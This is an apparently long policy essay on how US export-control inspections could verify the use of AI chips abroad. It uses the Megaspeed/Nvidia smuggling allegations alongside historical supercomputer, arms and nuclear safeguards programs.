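*DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang. This is an extreme example of the conflict of interest that arises when a seller inspects its customer. There is no public evidence that the affair influenced Nvidia's inspectors, and the attorney general has said the Justice Department has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law. Teter testified that Nvidia has also blocked several prospective deals involving Supermicro after looking into who would buy the servers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026).

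### Megaspeed's promised census

Megaspeed says it runs a lawful business and has cooperated with US inspections. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections, takes export control* (2026).

If the law firm's census found about 136,000 chips in Malaysia with the right serial numbers, it would be hard to argue that Megaspeed had shipped large numbers of them to China. But Megaspeed chose the firm and pays it, and a client can usually decide whether to publish its lawyers' findings. The firm would also need the sellers' lists to check the serial numbers, and even a complete census would not identify the customers who used the chips in 2024.

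### What the June 2025 visit established

Neither government has published the BIS agents' rating, the number of chips they saw or the documents they examined. The criminal investigation may be the reason. Most of what the public knows comes from other sources.

| Evidence | What it indicates | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BIS visit and interview, June 2025 | The chief executive met the agents | What the agents found, and whether they saw any chips |
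| US officials' reported findings in Malaysia | Some controlled chips were in a data center, still in boxes | Whether the chips were waiting for installation or resale |
| Customs and trade records | About 136,000 chips went to the Malaysian subsidiary, and imports continued after Nvidia's stop | Whether the chips left Malaysia again |
| Nvidia's visits | Nvidia says it found the hardware | Whether Nvidia had a complete list |
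| Statements from data center operators | Two of eight said they had no Megaspeed hardware | Whether it had been there earlier |

Assuming the labels were accurate, the boxes in Malaysia showed only that the chips inside had not yet gone to China and were not being used to train anyone's model. It would have taken a return visit to show whether Megaspeed installed them.

The visit's effect on Nvidia is also uncertain. The joint statement dates the visit and the halt in sales to the same month but does not connect them. Nvidia might have reacted to the visit, the May request for records or its own trouble with the boxes.

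Nvidia's lawyer, Teter, also emailed BIS staff about the case in August 2025, and they declined to meet, according to a *New York Times* report summarized in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Later that year, the Commerce Department reportedly paused its work at the Justice Department's request. Two agencies questioning the same witnesses can damage a criminal case, so a request from prosecutors is a more ordinary explanation for the pause than intervention by Teter, which some have suspected because of the timing. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book".

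In late November 2026, 17 months after the visit, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List over suspected diversion to China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, the chip firm at the centre of the Nvidia* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The allegation that smugglers staged fake servers

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. They allege that the three conspired to divert American servers containing Nvidia chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The three allegedly used false documents and "staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors", according to MCAC's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Maryland state copy of the Justice Department's announcement.

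Prosecutors say the defendants put thousands of replica servers in a warehouse where the Southeast Asian company was supposed to be storing its purchases, Fortune (2026) reported. The real servers had allegedly already gone to China. The replicas allegedly passed one inspection and then a Commerce Department audit.

If this is true, the auditors accepted equipment that looked right without testing whether it worked. Plugging in a few of the machines and querying them would have exposed the replicas.

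Keeping the servers in a warehouse should also have raised questions. According to Bot Mutiny, prosecutors say more than $510 million of servers reached China in a few weeks in spring 2025. A company that borrowed that much at 10% would pay about $1 million a week in interest while the servers sat in storage. An auditor could have asked when the company planned to install them, then called the data center that was supposed to receive them.

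Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export control laws, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The plea supports the prosecutors' central claim but does not prove every detail about the inspections. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which said the alleged conduct broke its policies, according to CFO Dive.

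Prosecutors connected this case to Megaspeed on December 8, when the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Chinese businessman Shuwei "Sam" Shao for allegedly conspiring with Liaw, Chang and others to divert servers, including on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Shao is also a fugitive, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants, and the charges do not accuse Nvidia or Jensen Huang of taking part. The allegation about replicas concerns the Southeast Asian company's warehouse, so it is not evidence that anyone deceived the agents who visited Megaspeed.

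The new indictment describes a check that worked at first. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that the server maker put a compliance hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025, four months before the BIS visit. According to prosecutors, Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the server maker's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and allegedly texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

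### What conditions at the time of sale would have changed

Megaspeed probably bought most of its chips without a license, because sales to Singapore and Malaysia generally didn't need one before November 2026 unless the buyer had a Chinese parent. BIS therefore had no license condition it could use to demand entry. That may be why Singapore called the visit voluntary.

A disclosure condition would have raised questions early. Cotton's letter describes Megaspeed as a spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese cloud company that he says is government-owned. According to Dubitsky, the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba's Singapore arm had lent money to Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as collateral. An examiner who read that loan agreement would have seen that a Chinese technology company might take over the chips if Speedmatrix failed to repay.

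The examiner could also have asked who would pay for so much computing power. At the illustrative price of $2.50 per chip per hour, with customers using the chips 70% of the time, 136,000 chips would generate about $2.1 billion in revenue a year. A company founded in 2023 should have been able to name the customers who would provide that revenue, or at least show its lender's forecast.

Megaspeed might have been able to disclose large Chinese customers and still receive its chips, because Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad without a license until November 2026. BIS could then have checked whether the chips were being used as stated. If Megaspeed had said that a customer was waiting for 10,000 chips, and those chips were still in boxes six months later, BIS would have had a specific reason to return.

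An access condition would probably have mattered more. It would have listed the Malaysian buildings where the chips were supposed to run, and refusing to open a box would have breached the license. BIS could have approved the chips in batches and inspected one batch before releasing the next. It could also have refused to license the 17,544 chips that arrived in November 2025, even if Nvidia's partners were willing to deliver them.

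Neither condition would have fully dealt with orders placed under another name. Even under the November 2026 rule, BIS would generally not receive an application from a Japanese buyer, so it would depend on the seller to notice such an order. If the prosecutors are right about Liaw, a senior figure at the seller knew where the chips were going and did not intend to report it. BIS might catch such an order by requiring sellers to report large sales in exempt countries and then calling the buyers' data centers.

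BIS could also require sellers to report when a customer fails their checks. By the end of February 2025, the Commerce Department, the Singaporean police and the server maker's compliance staff all had doubts about Megaspeed. If they had shared those doubts then, inspectors might have visited in March, before most of the events in the indictment.

### Lessons from a few cases

These cases give BIS good reason to test that equipment works. The allegation about replicas remains unproven, but testing is a small enough burden that BIS need not wait for a verdict. The disputed count of Megaspeed's chips is also a strong reason not to rely on one company's list. BIS should compare Nvidia's list with the server makers' before any site visit.

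Working with the host government also looks worthwhile. Singapore could impound a passport on the day of the visit, which BIS agents had no power to do. But its police could not trace the servers without foreign records, so the United States needs to share information as well as request it.

The cases don't establish whether Megaspeed diverted chips, or how many. Large purchases, Chinese financing and boxes in a warehouse are consistent with smuggling, but also with a badly run cloud company that rented chips to Chinese customers when that was legal. The December indictment makes smuggling more likely, and a trial may provide better evidence.

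These cases also can't show how often inspections fail. The U.S. Department of Commerce and U.S. Department of Justice count 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling under the Trump administration, but these are only the cases in which investigators found enough evidence to bring charges. The count excludes buyers that decided not to smuggle because they expected a visit, and smugglers whose replicas nobody noticed. If replicas fooled auditors at one site, the failure rate would be 0.5% if 200 sites had been inspected, but 25% if only four had. BIS could narrow the range by publishing how many AI chip sites it has visited and how it rated them.

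## What earlier checks on supercomputers and chip factories showed

Outsiders don't know how many AI chip sites BIS has visited, but older programs are better documented. In the 1980s, the United States began selling supercomputers to countries it only partly trusted, on condition that the buyer limit who used them and for what. Congress later required a visit to every fast computer sold to certain countries, and its auditor, GAO, counted how many took place. A program that began in 2007 let selected factories in China buy chipmaking equipment more easily if they accepted inspections.

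### The Cray in Delhi

The United States and Japan made most of the world's supercomputers in the 1980s. In 1984 they agreed to coordinate sales to other countries, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress. India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. American officials feared that Indian scientists would use it to design nuclear weapons, or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier.

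Washington first asked for American operators and surprise inspections as conditions for selling India a supercomputer. India objected that these demands infringed its sovereignty, and by December 1986 the Americans had reportedly dropped them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. In October 1987, India settled for a weaker model than it had wanted, with one processor instead of two. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* put the price at $20 million.

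The computer, a Cray X-MP, was inaugurated at a weather center in Delhi in March 1989, and Americans controlled access to it after all. ThePrint's *Indian-born scientist wrote to Obama on fossil fuel lobby*, a report on a talk by Jagdish Shukla, the meteorologist who set the machine up, describes high fences and layers of armed guards. Only Cray employees and American citizens could enter the computer room. The machine stayed under direct American security until 1994, according to Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray*.

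These restrictions seem to have worked, at least against people who asked openly. In May 1992, the *Times of India* reported that the system's guards had turned away engineers who wanted to run urgent calculations for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. The report is fairly good evidence because it was written to complain about American high-handedness rather than to promote the safeguards. But if an engineer had disguised a missile calculation as a weather model, it would not have been reported.

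Cray also lost a sale because of the conditions, according to a 1993 article by Stuart Auerbach, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021). Cray had built a second machine, worth $10 million, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American agencies argued for two years about how to keep weapons designers from using it, and India gave up waiting in December 1992. By then the technology was 11 years old and nobody else wanted the computer, so Cray used it to test spare parts.

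India had meanwhile spent $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked as many as 256 small computers that anyone could buy. On paper, the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the undelivered Cray. It cost about $350,000, and its buyers included two research institutes in Russia. India did not need anyone's permission to use it for nuclear work.

Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a Washington research group, told Auerbach that India's need to build its own machine vindicated the American policy. He had a point, because the Param was harder to use than a Cray. One engineer who had moved a weather program onto the Param told Martin and Raghuram that the results were inexact, though by then the engineer worked for Cray's owner. India's main nuclear research center was also planning to buy a Cray in 1996, even though it had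 built its own supercomputer. The American refusal probably slowed some Indian research, but it also gave India a reason to develop computers that no American would inspect.

### What a security plan asked of the buyer

The buyer of a supercomputer promised to follow a security safeguard plan, which became a condition of the license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* gives a later standard version. The buyer could run only approved kinds of work and could not upgrade or move the computer without permission. The buyer's security staff had to approve each user, inspect programs where necessary and remove any that broke the license conditions. The computer had to log who used it, and the buyer had to keep the logs for at least two years.

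American officials could inspect the site at short notice. Besides confirming that the computer was still there, they could analyze the programs, compare the logs with the approved uses, and check whether each user was acceptable.

The plan also required BIS authorization for remote "computational access", meaning the ability to create, load or run a program. A scientist who uploaded a new program had computational access, but a bank clerk who entered transactions into an approved program did not.

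*Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (Federal Register, 1996) estimated that each usage log would take five minutes and each monthly report 30 minutes. The estimate left out the guards and the effect on staff who could no longer use their own equipment. Tech Monitor reported that the Hong Kong Observatory had to keep the Cray supercomputer it bought behind a glass wall, under 24-hour cameras. A senior forecaster there complained of being able to see the computer but not touch it.

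Some buyers could not accept such a plan. American officials at first opposed a sale to an Israeli site that was off-limits to visitors, according to Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*. They approved it after the United States raised its definition of a supercomputer to 7,000 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The machine was slower than that, so it no longer needed a plan, even though the site was still closed to visitors.

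Another proposed sale to Israel would have given scientists access to a Cray supercomputer over an open network. Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* reports that one American official thought safeguards were impossible "with such wide access". Cray argued that weapons designers would avoid a shared network because others might see their work. The Energy Department came around to approving the Cray but opposed the sale of some smaller computers, on which secret work would be harder to detect. A similar argument applies to AI today, since a developer with something to hide may prefer its own small cluster to a large cloud company's.

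### A visit for every computer

In January 1996, the Clinton administration let exporters sell, without a license, computers of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to civilian buyers in about 50 "tier 3" countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. The exporter had to judge whether the buyer was really civilian. In 1997, several computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China without a license.

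Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998, which became law on November 18, 1997. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling such a computer to a tier 3 country, and they needed a license if another agency objected within ten days. Commerce also had to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sent to those countries, licensed or not, though the law set no deadline for the visits.

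GAO published the first year's results in September 1999:

| Destination | Computers exported | Visits completed | Share visited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 14 other countries | 35 | 9 | 26% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

Of the 190 computers in China that nobody had visited, 105 arrived before the two governments agreed on visits in June 1998. Another 82 came later but lacked the Chinese certificate that the agreement required, because American exporters did not yet have to obtain one. Commerce thought it futile to ask to visit either group. Requests to visit the remaining three were pending.

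Commerce told Congress that all 104 completed visits had favorable results. That total excluded an unfinished check in which Commerce had found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

The visits were quick compared with what a data center would need. Commerce usually sent two agents abroad for two or three weeks, who also did pre-license checks and explained the rules to local businesses. In fiscal year 1998, teams made two trips to Russia and one each to Israel, Egypt and India. If these teams had made all 85 visits completed in those countries, they would have averaged 17 per trip, or between one and two per working day. Embassy staff made some of the visits, so the true pace was probably slower.

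An agent could record a computer's serial number, look for upgrades, and ask who had remote access and why. Commerce's guidelines also told agents to notice whether security seemed too strict for a commercial building. These checks would not reveal what the computer had calculated the week before, and Energy Department officials told GAO that a user could easily conceal this. Experts could find out by examining the computer's internal data, but that would be costly and intrusive. The safeguard plan gave officials the right to examine that data, but in practice the government left most monitoring of use to exporters.

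The ten-day paperwork review of advance notices stopped or changed far more sales than the visits did. GAO found that agencies objected to 101 of the 938 sales that exporters proposed between February 1998 and March 1999. Commerce approved 16 of these with conditions and denied six. It returned the other 79 applications, typically because the exporter withdrew or did not supply missing information, and exporters resubmitted few of them. Some exporters sold a computer just below 2,000 MTOPS instead. An objection did not prove bad intent, and some of the 101 buyers were surely harmless.

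### How faster computers overtook the law

Commerce complained that the visits took agents away from investigations and would soon become impossible because computers were getting faster and cheaper. GAO was skeptical because Commerce could not name any other check it had skipped. But Commerce was right about the trend. The Clinton administration expected companies to sell individual chips above 2,000 MTOPS by early 2000, according to a statement published by the Bureau of Industry and Security. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, McLoughlin and Fergusson reported. Under the original threshold, American officers would have had to inspect ordinary office computers across China.

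Congress had allowed the president to raise the threshold for advance notices, but the threshold for visits at first stayed at 2,000 MTOPS. In October 1999, Congress tied the visit threshold to the one for notices. The threshold rose to 6,500 MTOPS in January 2000 and 12,500 that August, and was due to rise to 28,000 in February 2001. By 2004, exporters had to file post-shipment reports only for computers above 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the original threshold, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*.

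Old cases remained open after these changes. In January 2002, a Commerce official testified that about 700 inspections were outstanding, some for computers so slow that they no longer needed controls.

The requirement has no clear end date. Advance notices stopped in March 2001, and in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law. In April 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced MTOPS with a new measure and deleted the separate section on fast computers from its regulations, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). But the government still reported to Congress under the 1998 law when it raised the threshold again in a 2011 BIS rule. As of July 2026, exporters still had to report some sales to tier 3 countries, according to eCFR's *High performance computers*, though raising the threshold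 had achieved most of what repeal would have done.

The computers kept their military value as they became common. GAO reported that American weapons designers used computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS for the Joint Strike Fighter, for example, and roughly 10,000 to 21,000 MTOPS for simulating nuclear blasts. By August 2000, Russia and China could buy computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS without a license. The administration mainly argued that it could no longer control such computers, not that they had become harmless.

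Buyers could also link several slower computers. In December 2000, GAO reported that engineers had reached about 70,000 MTOPS this way with ordinary parts, and called the control system ineffective. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, cautioned that such clusters were harder to operate than to build. This difficulty probably gave the United States some time, but not much, since China and India already had the necessary skills.

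### Trusted chip factories in China

BIS created the original validated end user program in June 2007 so that it could worry less about reliable buyers. Approved companies could buy without individual licenses if they accepted periodic reviews of their records, and on-site reviews if American officials wanted them. Unlike licensed shipments, their purchases did not require a post-shipment verification, according to eWeek's *GAO Seeks Suspension of High-Tech Export Program*.

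The first five companies were Applied Materials China, National Semiconductor, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), Shanghai Hua Hong NEC and BHA Aerocomposite Parts. Milhollin's Wisconsin Project soon objected that Hua Hong and BHA had ties to Chinese state groups that supplied the military. Commerce could not easily check this because China had not yet agreed to on-site reviews.

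GAO found that BIS's procedures for on-site reviews were still in draft in September 2008, 15 months after the program began. Only one of the three companies approved to receive chipmaking equipment and materials had received any by June 2008, according to FreightWaves' *GAO calls on Commerce to suspend VEU program*. That December, The Washington Times (2008) obtained a draft rule that would have suspended the program, but the program continued after China agreed to site visits.

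Officials may lose trust in a company over time. In December 2020, the Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List, citing the risk that its technology would reach the Chinese military.

The program later protected foreign-owned factories from new American controls. In October 2022, BIS restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China but gave the South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix a waiver for their plants there. In 2023, after working with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting chip supplies, BIS extended this permission through the companies' validated end user status, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is Loophole, Plans to Delist Samsung, SK Hynix* (2025).

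On August 29, 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw the status from Samsung's plant, SK hynix's plant and a factory in Dalian that SK hynix had bought from Intel. The change took effect on December 31. BIS called the program a "loophole" because it let some foreign companies send equipment to China without specific licenses, Export Compliance Daily reported. That had been the program's purpose since 2007, so BIS was objecting to the policy itself. It did not report that an inspector had found missing equipment. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, called the withdrawal selfish.

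The factories now need licenses to receive controlled goods from their suppliers, and even from their parent companies, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*. BIS said it intended to grant licenses to keep existing plants running, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology. Samsung, SK hynix and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, whose plant in Nanjing lost the same status, reportedly received annual licenses for 2026.

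An annual license gives BIS a regular chance to ask questions and change the conditions. It also makes investment riskier, even for a company that has passed every inspection. For data centers, a three-year approval that BIS renews after a satisfactory visit might be a better compromise. Operators could plan ahead, and BIS would not have to withdraw a permanent privilege to get them to respond to its concerns.

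### Old supercomputers and today's AI chips

| | Fast computers of the 1980s and 1990s | AI chips in 2026 | Effect on checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 390 exports to tier 3 countries in a year | About 136,000 chips to one buyer, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary | Officers have to sample the chips or query them electronically |
| Size | A large cabinet, or several tons for a Cray | A module that one person can carry | A count goes out of date sooner |
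| Resale value | Cray found no buyer for its unsold machine | About $35,000 per chip, with many willing buyers | Theft and resale are more tempting |
| Networking | Running a large cluster took unusual skill | Companies sell racks of chips already linked together | The total at a site matters more than any one machine |
| Remote use | Forbidden under the standard plan unless BIS approved | The normal way to sell computing power | A guard at the door cannot control the users |

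The earlier experience with advance notices applies well to AI chips because officials can ask about a buyer before delivery wherever the chips are going, while a visit depends on the host government. Any certificates that a visit requires should be in place before the first shipment, since officials could not visit 82 computers in China that lacked them.

Congress would be unwise to order a visit to every site above a fixed amount of computing power. The November 2026 rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP for Chinese customers equals 300 chips of the kind in Nvidia's GB200 racks. If chips became two and a half times as powerful in each of the next two generations, 48 chips would reach the threshold, fewer than one rack holds now. BIS would then have to choose between checking many small customers and raising the threshold. Raising it automatically would be a mistake, because a given amount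 of computing power can become more dangerous as developers find better ways to train models. A law could instead require visits to a random share of sites and let BIS adjust the threshold if it explained the effect on security each time.

The security plan would suit a national laboratory or a weather center, where a few hundred people run known programs. BIS would not need to invent one, because its regulations still required security plans for computer exports to Country Group D:1 in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile. A cloud company with thousands of users could not have an officer approve each one or read every program, but the plan's distinction between running a program and entering data into one would still help. Someone who asks a chatbot a question resembles the bank clerk, while a customer who rents 2,000 chips and loads its own software needs much closer checks.

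Remote monitoring has only partly improved since 2000, when officials warned GAO that an owner could tamper with a tracking device and that monitoring a computer from afar would not reveal what it was being used for. Nvidia's signing keys now make tampering harder, but they don't reveal how a computer is being used either.

American suppliers also had more influence over a supercomputer after delivery than they have over AI chips. India signed a maintenance agreement with Cray on the same day in May 1988 as the purchase contract, according to Rajya Sabha (1988), the record of India's upper house of parliament. Chip factories similarly depend on their equipment makers for parts and engineers. A data center can replace a faulty chip from its own stock and keep running, so losing the supplier's support would take longer to hurt it.

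After India lost the Cray, it linked small computers that it was free to buy. Export controls can likewise lead today's buyers to build alternatives, but some are more able to do so than others. The United States now controls the AI chips themselves, and a Malaysian cloud company that dislikes inspections cannot make its own. China has chip factories, and Huawei already links 384 of its own weaker chips into a system that competes with Nvidia's racks.

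## What arms, nuclear and chemical inspections can teach

Inspectors have visited other countries for decades to check exported weapons, nuclear material and chemical plants. Arms-exporting governments make these inspections a condition of sale, much as BIS does with chips. Nuclear and chemical inspectors work for international organizations, under treaties that require a country to admit them regardless of who supplied its equipment.

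### American weapons in foreign hands

The State Department's Blue Lantern program covers weapons and military services that American companies export. Under the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *End-use monitoring*, officials can check any export that the department licenses. They can check a buyer before they approve the license, between approval and shipment, or after delivery.

They choose cases partly by comparing the names on applications with a watch list of about 295,000 entries. In fiscal year 2025 they reviewed 173,514 matches and began checks on more than 390 licenses or applications in 82 countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*. They closed more than 350 cases that year and rated 27% unfavorable. The unfavorable share was more than a third the year before, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense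 export checks find continued problems*.

The most common problem was a refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases, up from 32. In another 29 cases, officials had damaging information about a party or thought the party unreliable. In 20, they could not confirm the order or its receipt, in nine they could not confirm that the foreign party existed, and in five the buyer had nowhere secure to store the goods. These add up to more than 27% of the closed cases, so some cases probably had more than one problem.

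The comparable figure for BIS's checks related to Russia and Belarus is 19.5%. It combines unfavorable and unverified results because BIS counts a refusal to cooperate as unverified. Both agencies choose suspicious cases to check, so neither figure measures how many buyers cheat. After an unfavorable result, the State Department can deny the license, remove a party from it, add names to the watch list or refer the case to its compliance office.

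The Defense Department's Golden Sentry program covers weapons that the US government sells or gives to other governments. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Golden Sentry End-Use Monitoring Program* lists four duties that a recipient government accepts: to use the weapons only as intended, to get US consent before transferring them, to guard them about as well as the United States would, and to let US officials observe how it uses them.

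For ordinary equipment, embassy officials must make at least one check every three months, and may do so while visiting a base for another reason. Each year, sensitive items, such as some missiles and night vision devices, are inventoried by serial number and their storage sites are reviewed. DSCA's *Chapter 8, End Use Monitoring*, the program's manual, requires the military services to report these items' serial numbers before shipping them, so an inspector starts with a list that the buyer did not write. Some missile containers also carry seals, and one official told auditors that a broken seal was the cue to examine the missile for tampering.

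### What auditors found in Golden Sentry

War makes the yearly inventory hard to complete. The Dayton Daily News, citing an inspector general's audit, reported that 69% of the sensitive items available for inspection in Israel had up-to-date reviews before the war in Gaza, and 44% did in November 2024. The rest were more than 30 days overdue. Officials blamed the fighting and a shortage of staff. They also could not track 42 deliveries containing more than four million munitions, according to *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (Noury, 2025).

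The DoD Office of Inspector General (2024) found that the share of weapons in Ukraine overdue for inventory fell from 60% in June 2023 to 12% in May 2024, partly because Ukrainian forces began to count the weapons themselves and report the results. Self-reporting is a reasonable substitute when a visit could get an inspector killed, but that reason doesn't apply to a data center in Johor.

A more basic weakness is that the checks were not designed to detect whether a buyer uses its weapons for a forbidden purpose, a finding that GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) repeats from an earlier audit. An inspector can confirm that a missile is in its container, but an inventory does not record where a helicopter flew last month. Similarly, confirming that chips are in their rack does not show BIS how the buyer uses them.

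Follow-up was also weak. In February 2025, the Defense Department was tracking 158 possible violations. Of these, 53 were still open, including 23 that the State Department had known about for more than three years. In one case, an adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile and officials had its serial number, but the responsible State Department official had not investigated. GAO looked closely at 12 incidents in 12 countries. While these were under investigation, US officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those countries.

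Some embassy officials preferred to fix a problem quietly with the buyer, and one Defense Department official said that colleagues might not report badly stored night vision devices for fear of harming relations. The pressure to keep quiet would be at least as strong with a government that has just promised billions of dollars of investment in American data centers. The State Department has occasionally acted, in one case suspending security assistance to a country that had transferred American equipment without permission. But a seller's threat to cut off supplies does little to deter violations if the officials who approve new sales don't know about old ones.

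### Swiss inspectors in Jordan

Switzerland runs one of the few European programs of this kind. Since November 2012 it has been able to reserve a right to visit when it licenses an arms export, to check whether the buyer has kept its promise not to pass the weapons on. By the end of 2024 it had made 65 visits in 40 countries, or about five a year, according to *Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial im Jahr 2024* (2025) from the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), which issues the licenses.

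In February 2025, Swiss inspectors in Jordan could verify only slightly more than a third of the weapons they had come to see, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today*. Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors* reports that Jordan did not let them inspect some weapons and that they found "no trace" of others. The Swiss report said only that officials would take the result into account when Jordan next applied.

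Germany has a firmer policy. Buyers of small arms outside its circle of close partners must agree to a later visit before Germany grants the license. If a buyer then refuses the visit, Germany in principle stops supplying it with weapons of war until it allows one, according to the government's report for 2025 to the Bundestag. Government buyers of small arms must also promise to destroy either the weapons they are replacing or, when they retire them, the new ones. A similar promise for AI chips would cover their disposal, which most sales contracts do not. A company that upgrades every three years has thousands of older chips to dispose of, and many of them will still be worth smuggling.

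Swiss voters may have made such visits rarer. On November 29, 2026, 54.3% of them approved a looser arms export law, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026). Under the text in Swissvotes' *Kriegsmaterialgesetz* (2026), the government no longer has to demand a promise not to re-export, though it still may where foreign policy, neutrality or security requires it. If a buyer makes no such promise, inspectors have nothing to verify. Supporters argued that the arms industry needed the change, according to Keaten (2026), in *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners*. A seller that wants more customers can loosen the rules on which its right to inspect depends.

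### Accounting for nuclear material

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They must also accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting, on all the nuclear material they use for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out these safeguards, which cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations and involve about 3,000 inspections and similar visits a year.

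A country declares the design of each nuclear facility and how much nuclear material the facility holds, then reports every change. About once a year, the operator measures its stock while inspectors check a sample. Inspectors compare the measured stock with the reported amount, as they would for a data center's declared chips, and the International Atomic Energy Agency calls any difference "material unaccounted for".

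At an ordinary power reactor, the uranium is in numbered fuel assemblies, which are bundles of rods several meters long, so accounting for it mostly means counting them. Accounting is much harder at plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or powder, because some of it sticks to the pipes and every measurement has an error. Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated in 1990 that a large plant separating plutonium from used fuel could lose about 246 kilograms a year, enough for some 30 bombs, before the annual balance reliably revealed the loss. Chips resemble the fuel assemblies because they are separate items that can be counted.

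Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. For decades its standard seal was a small metal cap with a unique pattern of scratches inside. Inspectors cut the cap off and sent it to Vienna for comparison with a photograph. An intact seal lets inspectors skip a container they have already counted, though it does not prevent theft. The same method would suit chips in storage. If officials had counted and sealed the boxes they reportedly found in a Malaysian data center in the Megaspeed case, a later visitor could have confirmed in minutes whether anyone had opened them. Seals would work badly on running servers, because technicians open them for repairs.

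### A goal in kilograms and months

The IAEA decides how much checking is enough by setting two goals. The first is to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of material (8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium), which is roughly enough to make one bomb. The second is to detect the loss in time, traditionally within one month for separated plutonium, which a country could quickly turn into a weapon, and within three months for plutonium still inside used fuel.

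Suppose a cooling pond holds 1,000 used fuel assemblies, each containing about 4.5 kilograms of plutonium. Two of them exceed 8 kilograms, so inspectors need a good chance of noticing that two are missing. If they check *n* assemblies at random, the probability of missing both gaps is

(1,000 − *n*)/1,000 × (999 − *n*)/999.

For a 90% chance of detection, the chance that inspectors miss the diversion must be no more than 0.1. With a sample of *n* = 684 assemblies, it is 0.316 × 0.315, or just under 0.1. Inspectors would have to identify those 684 assemblies underwater every three months. The agency uses so many cameras because it is much cheaper to have a camera show that nobody has moved anything.

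Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, argued in the 1990s that a skilled designer could make a weapon from far less than 8 kilograms, and that the agency should cut its figures to about an eighth of their size. Because the agency publishes its goals, critics can dispute them, and managers can work out how many inspectors and cameras they need.

BIS has published nothing comparable for AI chips. The November 2026 rule sets a quantity threshold for Chinese customers but no deadline for detecting a diversion. One possible goal is to detect a diversion before the missing chips could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3. If the chips worked together perfectly, BIS would have about five months for 758 missing H100s, 58 days for 2,000 and less than six days for 20,000.

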